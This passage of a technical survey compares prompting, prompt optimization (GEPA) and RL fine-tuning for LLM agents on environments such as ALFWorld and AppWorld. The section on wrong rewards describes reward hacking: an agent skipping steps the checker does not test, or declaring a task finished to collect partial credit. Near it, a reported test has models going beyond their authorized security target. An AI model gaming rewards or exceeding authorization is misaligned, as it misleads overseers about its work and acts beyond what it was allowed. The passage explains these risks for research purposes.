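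Two studies from 2026 suggest that many models newer than Gemma 2, which dates from 2024, still behave this way. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had models choose between two buttons and found that they explored too little, both when the buttons were equally poor and when one was clearly better. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed how the choices looked but not the underlying strategy.

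*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models on more realistic problems. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their choices avoided uncertainty more than those of every predictive policy in the comparison, including a greedy one. Allowing the models to reason made them avoid uncertainty even more. The study calls this a gap between intention and ability. The models tried to follow their plans to explore, but the options they picked added little new information.

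That is a different fault from the one in Gemma 2, which worked out the right button and then pressed another. A harness can correct Gemma 2's fault by carrying out the choice the model calculated. If the model cannot tell which option would be informative, the harness needs its own method for choosing what to explore, such as UCB.

Current models can explore to some extent despite both faults, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Those games involve no chance, so a single try can settle a question. In a bandit, rewards are random, so an agent has to return to options that have already given poor results.

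### Rewriting the prompt automatically

People who write prompts for agents also learn from experience. They run the agent, read what went wrong and change the wording. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto, because the method keeps a population of prompts and selects among them. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on three training tasks.
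2. Collect the full trace of each run, its score, and any text that the scoring program can supply, such as an error message.
3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went well or badly and writes a new version of the prompt. Its instructions tell it to include specific facts about the task and any strategy that would work more widely.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score has not improved.
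5. Otherwise, run it on every task in a validation set, record each result, and add it to the pool.

When the rollout budget runs out, the method returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. Because that prompt must work on new tasks, the search favors general lessons over notes about a single environment, such as one particular kitchen.

The choice in step 1 is a bandit problem of its own. Always rewriting the best prompt is greedy, and the search can get stuck refining an idea that has no more to give. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task. Suppose four validation games give these results:

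| Prompt | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | solved | solved | failed | solved |
| Q | failed | failed | solved | failed |
| R | solved | failed | failed | failed |

GEPA drops R because P does at least as well on every game and better on some. It keeps Q, which solves only game 3, because no other prompt solves that game. It then picks P with probability 3/4 and Q with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of games each one leads. Later rewrites can therefore still use whatever Q contains about game 3.

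### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, which changes only the prompts, with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each rollout against others of the same task. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO updated the model's weights, using 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
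| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA, getting outside help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
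| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts on the validation set and learned from only a few hundred. On AIME, GRPO scored six points higher. Advice in a prompt seems to help most when the model lacks some fact about how the task works, and a hard mathematics problem depends more on skill.

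GEPA also received more information than GRPO, which was given only a score. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA won by the most, its feedback identified the documents the agent had failed to find. Using richer feedback is partly the point of GEPA, since text can carry information that a single number cannot, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of that feedback from the benefit of changing prompts instead of weights.

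GRPO might also have improved further, since it ran for a fixed 500 steps and trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Training the whole model on a shorter version of HoVer produced a similar gap, but the researchers note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their results support the claim that optimizing prompts improves performance faster when rollouts are limited, but they don't show which method does better with many rollouts.

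A learned prompt can also be used with another model. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on the same six tasks by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself.

None of the six tasks is an interactive environment in the sense that ALFWorld is. HotpotQA and HoVer come closest, because the system searches Wikipedia, reads what it finds and writes another query. But the number and order of steps are fixed in advance, and the queries don't change Wikipedia. PUPA includes one exchange with an outside model. For IFBench, the system writes an answer and then revises it, and for the two mathematics tasks, it writes a single reply.

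### A test in interactive environments

*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA on ALFWorld and AppWorld. The agent was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with its weights frozen. A stronger model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, read the agent's traces and rewrote its prompt. For ALFWorld, the budget was 2,000 rollouts on 150 training and 50 validation games, and the final test used the 134 games set in unfamiliar rooms.

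| Prompt | ALFWorld | AppWorld, normal tests | AppWorld, harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 66.9% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| GEPA, rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| GEPA, rewritten by Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 52.9% | 32.5% |
| GEPA-Curator, rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | 58.7% | 46.2% |
| GEPA-Curator, rewritten by Claude Opus 5 | 98.4% | 68.8% | 46.4% |

These gains are large and, unlike Reflexion's gains from repeated attempts, they carried over to new games. With plain GEPA, the choice of rewriting model changed the ALFWorld score by 13 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Opus 5's existing knowledge, passed on as text, so a builder with only gpt-oss-120b can't count on the same results.

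GEPA-Curator, the team's own addition, deals with rollouts that fail for reasons unrelated to the prompt, a problem that matters more in interactive environments than in question answering. If a shop's purchase button is broken for an hour, the rewriting model may add advice to look for other ways to pay, and this bad advice will stay in the prompt after the button works again. The curator keeps a history of every training task. It skips tasks whose failures seem to come from the environment or the scoring, and it gives the rewriting model a reliable earlier success at the same task if there is one.

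The curator version also drops GEPA's varied pool and keeps building on the latest accepted prompt. Yu and colleagues found that the pool made little difference in their tests, but Agrawal and colleagues found that it added about six points on four tasks, compared with always rewriting the best prompt. The pool may matter less when a stronger model rewrites the prompts or when each prompt is tested on more tasks before it is accepted, and Yu and colleagues used 16 tasks at a time instead of three.

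They did not train gpt-oss-120b with RL, so there is still no direct comparison between GEPA and RL on these environments. As a rough comparison, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The model solved 75.8% of the games after training with GRPO and 90.1% with the best RL method tested. The best rewritten prompt scores higher than either, and higher than Micheli and Fleuret's still smaller GPT-2, but it needs a model about 80 times the size of the RL-trained one, which makes every step the agent takes more expensive.

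## Training the weights on the task

When a builder can't improve the prompt any further, the next option is to train the model on the task with supervised fine-tuning, RL fine-tuning, or one followed by the other. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), for example, fine-tuned a phone-operating agent on more than 11,000 recorded trajectories and then trained it further with RL.

### Imitating successful episodes

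Supervised fine-tuning usually starts with a capable agent, often a larger prompted model, attempting a set of training tasks. A checking program discards the failed episodes, and the model being trained, called the student, learns to reproduce the rest. Usually only the tokens the agent wrote count towards the loss, as in Micheli and Fleuret's training of GPT-2. If the environment's tokens counted too, the student would spend part of its training learning to predict the simulator, and it might start generating observations itself instead of waiting for the environment to return them. Some researchers still include these tokens, as Yao and colleagues did when they trained their ReAct models on thoughts, actions and observations.

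The recipe is still in use. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on all of AppWorld's training tasks and kept only the trajectories that completed the task. This filter tests only the outcome, so trajectories with faulty steps can pass, and a student model trained on them learns those steps too. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct episodes that had ended in a correct answer and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in three of them.

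### Small trained models against large prompted ones

The ReAct paper, best known for its prompts, also includes an early fine-tuning experiment on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 trajectories in which prompted agents had answered correctly. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method they tried on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat the same methods on the 540B model, where the best scored 29.4%.

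Models fine-tuned on trajectories that included searches did much better than models fine-tuned to answer directly or to reason without searching. According to the researchers, training on bare answers makes a model memorize facts, some of them false, while training on searches teaches it a skill that works on new questions.

In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on other models. They prompted GPT-4 with ReAct examples, gave it a Google search tool, and kept 500 trajectories that ended in correct HotpotQA answers. They then fine-tuned smaller models using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

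| Model | ReAct prompt | Fine-tuned on 500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | – |

Fine-tuning improved every model, and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored higher than prompted GPT-3.5 with any of the three prompts tested. But prompted GPT-4 scored higher than all the fine-tuned models, with 42.0% using ReAct and 45.0% using a prompt that asked for reasoning without searches. Adding reasoning-only episodes to the training data raised fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to 41.0%. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so fine-tuned GPT-3.5 may be as accurate as GPT-4 with ReAct, though probably not as accurate as GPT-4 with the reasoning-only prompt. This is roughly what one would expect, since all the training data came from GPT-4. The fine-tuned models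 were also faster and cheaper to run because their prompts needed no examples.

The number of trajectories needed varied with the model. GPT-3.5 reached about 35% with 100, while the Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200. With too little data, fine-tuning can do worse than prompting. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the procedure with ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 and got 162 successful trajectories from 500 HotpotQA questions. The agent fine-tuned on them scored 27.8%, while a ReAct prompt with six examples scored 32.0%. Because the filter keeps only successful trajectories, it discards the most data where the prompted agent is weakest.

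### Fourteen environments at once

In *AgentGym*, Xi, Ding and colleagues (2025) went beyond question answering and built a single interface to 14 environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop, word games and simulated tools. They collected 6,130 successful trajectories from 11 of these environments and fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B on the combined set.

The resulting agent then attempted the training tasks in four rounds. After each round, the team added the episodes with full reward to the original trajectories and trained again. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the 11 environments and the average reward for a seventh, BabyAI, a grid world of navigation tasks.

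| Environment | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Fine-tuned | After practice | GPT-4-Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.5 | 66.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 2.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| BabyAI | 0.2 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | 0.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Movie database | 0.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 68.0 |
| Wordle | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |

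Training turned a model that was useless as a prompted agent into a good agent in several environments at once. GPT-4-Turbo still beat it in seven of the 11, including all the tool tasks. Practice did not improve the model's results in the maze and Wordle, which require reasoning more than knowledge of an environment's conventions. The test sets for the maze, Wordle and each tool had only 20 or 25 tasks, but most of the gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

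GPT-4-Turbo's low WebShop score makes prompting look less effective than it is. In 2022, PaLM reached 40% on WebShop with a ReAct prompt, though on a different set of requests. Some prompted models in this comparison failed because their output was in the wrong format. DeepSeek-R1 solved every Wordle puzzle but only 8% of the ALFWorld games, and Xi and colleagues found that its replies often broke the ReAct format and made up the environment's observations. Fine-tuning removes these errors, though a better parser or a clearer prompt might also remove some of them.

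### How small errors add up

Imitation becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, because demonstrations show only what to do in situations a competent agent gets into. Once the student makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. If every demonstration of the mug task has the agent picking up a mug, a student that picks up a bowl has no example of putting it back. Keeping only successful episodes makes this problem worse, because it removes most serious mistakes along with any attempts to recover from them.

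Suppose the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step and never recovers. It completes a task of T steps without error with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 2%, that is 85% for an eight-step task and 36% for a 50-step one. The expected number of steps spent off course is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

so doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the damage. A student that got back on course after one bad step would lose only about εT steps.

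This problem also affects prompted models, perhaps more. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning on one open model. In its simplest task, the agent chooses at each step whether to charge a store of energy or to work, and working yields a higher reward when the store is full. Both versions of the model had two optimal trajectories in the prompt, but one had also received supervised fine-tuning on optimal trajectories from 3,200 other tasks of the same kind. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that each agent missed.

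| Steps in the task | Random actions | Prompt only | Fine-tuned, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

By 15 steps, the prompted model was hardly better than chance. But the test put prompting at a disadvantage, because the harness took the most probable action immediately, without letting the model reason first. The fine-tuning also relied on a solver that could compute the optimal action, and few environments have one. The exemplars still mattered after training. On five-step tasks, replacing the two optimal trajectories with random ones raised the fine-tuned model's loss from about 3% to about 20%.

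One remedy for compounding errors is to let the student act and learn from the results, so that it trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### Turning rewards into weight updates

RL fine-tuning tries to maximize the expected reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)] over the trajectories that the agent itself produces. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so they vanish when we differentiate, which leaves

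∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | c_t) ].

This is the gradient for imitation with each trajectory weighted by its reward. If rewards are 1 or 0, the agent learns to imitate its own successful trajectories, much as AgentGym's agent did in its practice rounds.

This estimate is very noisy on its own. Solving an easy task that the agent nearly always solves changes the weights about as much as solving a difficult one for the first time. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward the agent normally gets on the task, from the rollout's reward. The difference is called the advantage. A good baseline removes much of the noise, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the rollout, because the probabilities of all trajectories sum to one.

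PPO, the older of the two common algorithms, trains an additional network called a critic to predict the baseline. GRPO does without a critic. It runs the same task G times and scores each rollout against its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G).

Suppose four rollouts of the mug task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes every token the agent wrote in the successful rollout more likely and every token it wrote in the others less likely.

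That includes tokens that didn't affect the result, such as those for a wasted trip to the shelf. This undeserved credit tends to cancel out over many groups, because useless trips occur in failed rollouts too. Separating the useful steps from the useless ones takes many more rollouts when episodes are long and the only reward comes at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem of credit assignment especially important for agents that act over many turns.

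Rollouts are expensive, so both algorithms can use a batch for several updates. They limit how far each update can go with the quantity

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A),

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent produced the rollout. With δ = 0.2, a token from a successful rollout that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it passes 0.12.

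### Why RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds

If all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 8% when p is 1% and 83% when p is 20%. At 1%, the builder has to run more than 90 rollouts on average to get one useful group.

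A better prompt raises p before any training, so prompting helps determine whether RL can start at all. Supervised fine-tuning can also raise p before RL begins. A builder can also give partial credit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded AppWorld agents during training for the fraction of a task's tests they passed, but counted only complete solutions in its evaluation.

Training can work from a very low starting success rate if there are enough rollouts. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) used GRPO to train a vision-language model on small visual games. The model's success rate on the card game EzPoints rose from 1.6% with a zero-shot prompt to 81.3% after training. On Frozen Lake it rose from 15.6% to 78.1%, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 13.5% to 80.4%. At a success rate of 1.6%, if rollouts were sampled in groups of eight,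 about one group in eight would contain a success.

### GLAM, and the value of what the model already knows

This way of training language-model agents goes back to *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac et al., 2023), which introduced a method called GLAM. The paper used a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 model in a text version of BabyAI. The agent has six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and gets tasks such as unlocking a door in a room with eight irrelevant objects. As in SayCan, the harness scores each command by the probability the model assigns to it. It converts these scores into a probability distribution, samples a command from it, and updates the model with PPO.

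The success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same network with nearly all its pretraining removed was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a small conventional RL agent. Pretraining on text therefore made RL much faster, even in a grid world with colored keys.

Carta and colleagues report that the model performed much better after RL than when used zero-shot, though the improvement was smaller on new kinds of task. When the agent had to pick up two objects in order, a combination absent from its training, it succeeded 12% of the time after RL and 7% without it. An agent choosing commands at random succeeded 5% of the time.

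They also compared RL with imitation on the simplest task, going to a named object. A model trained on 400,000 steps of demonstrations from a scripted bot that always succeeds reached 73% success. A model trained with RL for the same number of steps reached 82%. The imitating model may have fallen short of the bot because small errors took it into situations the bot never visited.

### AppWorld: the same model, prompted and trained

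AppWorld, with its nine applications, is a much harder test than a grid world. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on just 72 AppWorld tasks. They ran each task six times and rewarded each run with the fraction of the task's tests it passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and its harder tests include applications absent from training.

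| Model and method | Normal tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Same, imitating reference solutions | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Same, imitating its own successes | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Same, imitating its own successes over many rounds | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| Same, PPO with a critic | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| Same, GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| Same, LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.8 | 30.2 |
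| OpenAI o1, prompted | 61.9 | 36.7 |

A model trained with LOOP, the team's own algorithm, scored 32 points higher than the same model with a prompt and beat the much larger o1. The team's ranges come from running one trained model five times, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

In the second row, the model was trained to imitate the reference solutions, which were correct programs rewritten in the ReAct style, and it lost most of its ability. A likely reason is that whoever wrote the solutions already knew how each application worked, so a model that copies them learns to call functions without looking anything up first. In ALFWorld prompts, examples that went straight to the right cabinet did similar harm. Training the model to imitate its own successful episodes helped, perhaps because they show how an agent can succeed when it has to look things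 up.

One difference between LOOP and GRPO is how they calculate the advantage. LOOP subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this gives an advantage of 1 for the success and −1/3 for each failure. The two methods differ more with partial credit. GRPO gives rewards of 0.94, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a trivial difference counts as much as the difference between success and failure. LOOP gives 0.04 for the highest reward and about −0.01 for each of the others. Adding the division to LOOP, with nothing else changed, lowered its score on the normal tests by nine points.

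In rollouts after training, the agent looked up documentation about 60% more often than before and gave up after a failed call a third as often. It used words like "assuming" in its reasoning about one-thirtieth as often, and the word "dummy", a sign that it was making up a password, about a sixth as often.

Most of these habits could be written down in a page of instructions, so a carefully written prompt might have closed part of the gap. The baseline prompt was ordinary, and GEPA-Curator later made large gains on AppWorld by only rewriting a frozen model's prompt.

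*ProCredit* (2026) also found gains from training. It trained models of several sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks and averaged each RL result over three training runs. With a prompt alone, its 4-billion-parameter model completed 17.8% of the normal tests. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 19.9%, and GRPO, an RL method, raised it to 66.3%, starting again from the base model. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3%, 49.8% and 75.0%. The smaller model after RL therefore did far better than the larger one with a prompt alone.

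Training improves a model less when it already does well on the task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports that *UI-TARS-2* used reinforcement learning to raise an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, from 64.6% to 73.3%.

### When training collapses

RL training can also lose its early gains. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models, most with only 0.5 billion parameters, on a bandit task, Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop. On the bandit task and Sokoban, reward rose at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. The models reasoned about the bandit task in varied ways early in training, but later repeated the same phrases in every episode. The researchers call this the Echo Trap, in which updates reinforce whatever wording came with early rewards until the agent stops trying anything else.

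There is some warning before the collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among rollouts of the same task dropped sharply at update 40, while average reward was still near its best. Average reward collapsed at update 90. The size of the gradient spiked at about the same time, and the models rarely recovered after that.

This warning sign follows from the way advantages work. If all rollouts of a task earn nearly the same reward, they provide little learning signal, and GRPO's division by a small standard deviation can magnify the remaining differences into large updates. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most across rollouts. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The filter helped GRPO less.

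Training on WebShop didn't collapse, possibly because the model already did well there at the start. LOOP's agent also kept varying its actions. In 100 rollouts of one AppWorld task after training, it succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of calls. Collapse may therefore mainly affect small models in narrow games, but other difficulties remain at larger scale. Xi and colleagues found PPO too unstable to run across several environments together. Even when they trained a separate agent for each environment, PPO did worse on WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI than their simpler method of imitating successful attempts.

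Wang and colleagues also found that when reward depended only on success, models tended to stop reasoning and choose actions directly, or to write thoughts that didn't match the state of the game. The reward did not discourage this, because a lucky action after a false thought was rewarded as much as a successful action after a true one.

### When the reward is wrong

RL makes an agent better at earning its reward, which may not be what the builder wanted. If the checker for the mug task tests only whether a mug is on the desk, the agent can skip the washing. Researchers call this reward hacking. A prompted agent can take the same shortcut, but RL reinforces it, because any rollout that happens to take the shortcut gets a high advantage and the next update makes it more common.

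Partial credit can reward an agent for doing nothing. AppWorld's tests check that the agent made the requested changes and no others. An agent that declares a task finished without changing anything passes the tests for unrequested changes, so it can collect some reward. Full solutions earn more, but an agent that rarely finds one may settle for the partial reward.

*OpenMobile-2* addresses some of these problems with a reward formula that accounts for malformed replies and for episodes in which the agent claims to have finished but the checker finds the task incomplete. The checker used in training allows harmless extra changes to the phone, but the reported scores come from a stricter version that doesn't. Builders disagree about how detailed a reward should be. *ProCredit* adds credit for progress during the episode, whereas *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding the outcome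 alone can be enough for long tasks. Rewarding progress gives the agent more guidance, but each intermediate signal adds a way to earn reward without finishing the task.

The developers of the largest models face the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible security task will try to get around it by going beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI lists changes to both RL grading and pretraining data among its alignment improvements, so the drop can't be credited to better rewards alone.

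### Training by the developer

Until about 2024, people trained each agent for a single environment. AgentGym's mixture of environments was a small academic version of what large developers now do. DeepSeek, for example, uses RL on artificial agent tasks. OpenAI says Astra pairs advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". *Explore More, Drift Less* describes RL with checked outcomes as a core technique for training agents that act over many turns, and GRPO as its dominant algorithm.

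The effect is visible on AppWorld, where *ACCORD* (2026) tested newer models with an ordinary ReAct prompt and no training on the task. Qwen3.5-27B completed 71.4% of the normal tests and 63.1% of the harder ones, matching the larger LOOP-trained model on the first set and beating it by 17 points on the second. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 88.1% and 73.4%. A builder who trained a 32B model for this environment in early 2025 could have replaced it a year later by prompting a newer model.

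A similar prompt had given Qwen2.5-32B only 39.2%, so most of the difference must come from the models, and their developers' agent training is a likely cause. In 2026, a claim that prompting alone is enough usually means that a prompt plus the developer's training is enough. That is useful when choosing a model, but it is not evidence that agents can do without training. In AgentGym, Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small model with little such training, scored 2% on ALFWorld when prompted. PaLM-540B reached 57% in 2022, so scale could make up for some of the missing training.

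Further training can still help after the developer's own training. *ProCredit*'s 35B model doubled its score with 90 training tasks. However, its prompted score of 37.3% is far below the 71.4% that *ACCORD* got from a smaller model, and the two may differ in their prompts, reasoning settings and earlier training. The gain from RL depends heavily on the prompted baseline, so a builder deciding whether to train should first try the best available model with the best prompt on the task.

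## What happens when the wording or the environment changes

An agent that solves 90% of its test games may have learned how to clean a mug and put it on a desk, or which command tends to follow a particular prompt layout. A builder can't tell which from ordinary test scores, because the test games usually use the same prompt format and commands as the training games. To find out, the builder can keep the weights fixed, change one thing about the wording or the environment, and test the agent again.

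At least four things can change. In the mug task, the prompt might give the goal at the end instead of the beginning (new wording), or the goal might call for two clean mugs (a harder task). The command "clean" might become "rinse" (a new interface), or the agent might work in an online shop instead of a kitchen (a new environment).

Each test should compare the agent's score after the change with its own score before the change, to show how much it lost, and with the untrained model's score after the change, to show whether training still helps. An agent that drops from 90% to 60% has lost more than one that drops from 30% to 25%, but it still solves more than twice as many tasks.

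### New wording

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL makes an agent depend on the format of its training prompt. They call this dependence prompt overfitting, meaning that the agent earns much more reward with the format it trained on than with another that contains the same information.

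They used BabyAI-Text, the grid world from the GLAM experiments, and TWC-Medium, a text game about tidying a room. Every prompt gave the possible actions, the goal, the current observation and the agent's inventory, in one of five formats:

- P0 puts the four items on separate lines, in that order.
- P1 changes the order.
- P2 encloses each item in tags, like an XML file.
- P3 turns everything into a paragraph of ordinary prose.
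- P4 uses different section names, another order and some added context. The team kept it for testing.

The models were trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and each experiment was repeated five times. On TWC-Medium, training with prompt format P0 raised the success rate of Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters from at most 45% to over 90% on that format. Success then fell by more than 30% when the prompt switched to P3. In BabyAI-Text, switching to P2 caused a similar drop. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 90% on TWC-Medium with P0 and between 72% and 79% with P1 through P3. In one game with P2, an agent alternated between two useless actions four times before continuing with the task.

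Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of prompts. In the 78-million-parameter model, prompts describing different situations in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, while prompts describing the same situation in different formats averaged 0.38. They take this as a sign that the models capture the format more than the content. But the pattern was just as strong before RL, when the 780-million-parameter model did about equally well with all four formats, so it can't explain the overfitting by itself.

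One remedy is to train with all four formats. The team's own remedy trains with P0 alone but adds a contrastive loss, which penalizes the model for representing the same situation differently in different formats:

max(0, d_same − d_diff + 1).

Here d_same is the squared distance between the representations of one situation in two formats, and d_diff is the squared distance between those of two different situations. If d_same is 4 and d_diff is 0.5, the penalty is 4.5. The penalty is zero once d_diff exceeds d_same by at least 1. The full loss is the PPO loss plus half the average penalty over all pairs of formats. The agent doesn't have to play in the other formats, because the harness can rewrite already collected observations into them.

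| Training | TWC-Medium, 78M, P0–P3 | TWC-Medium, 78M, P4 | TWC-Medium, 780M, P0–P3 | TWC-Medium, 780M, P4 | BabyAI-Text, 780M, P0–P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | – | 38% | – | 41% |
| P0 only | 80% | – | 83% | – | 63% |
| All four formats | 88% | 77% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| P0 with contrastive loss | 94% | 92% | 89% | 86% | 82% |

Even training on P0 alone raised average success across the four formats, so these agents had learned a good deal about the task. The contrastive loss helped most with P4, which was not in the training data for either remedy. It also raised the model's accuracy on questions about how many objects were in a given place to 52%, from 13% after ordinary training on P0.

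These models were small and chose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, so the losses may differ in current agents. The test is easy to repeat with any model, since it needs only a few rewritten prompts.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in five of AgentGym's environments. They split the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them, then trained on one group and tested on both. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's success on hard tasks.

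| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | 10.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% |
| TextCraft | 16.0% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| BabyAI | 47.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Training on easy tasks gave most of the benefit of training on hard ones, though in SearchQA it gave only about two-thirds. This may be because much of what an agent learns is how the environment works, and easy and hard shopping requests, for example, use the same search box. A builder with few hard tasks can therefore still train a useful agent on easy ones.

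Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so it seems to be an option worth trying rather than a rule.

### A new interface

The tools available to an agent change more often than the tasks people use them for. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested prompted and trained agents under the same changes, which few studies do. They built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, measuring distances and calculating ticket prices, and replaced the place names and phone numbers with random strings so that no model could answer from memory.

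All three agents used Qwen2.5-7B. One had only a prompt describing the tools, one was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 6,050 examples, and one was trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The table shows each agent's success on 880 test questions.

| Change | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| Request reworded, sometimes vaguely | 21% | 78% | 75% |
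| Request surrounded by irrelevant detail | 14% | 75% | 61% |
| New label for a tool's arguments | 32% | 82% | 92% |
| One tool renamed with synonyms (average of three tests) | 27% | 79% | 90% |

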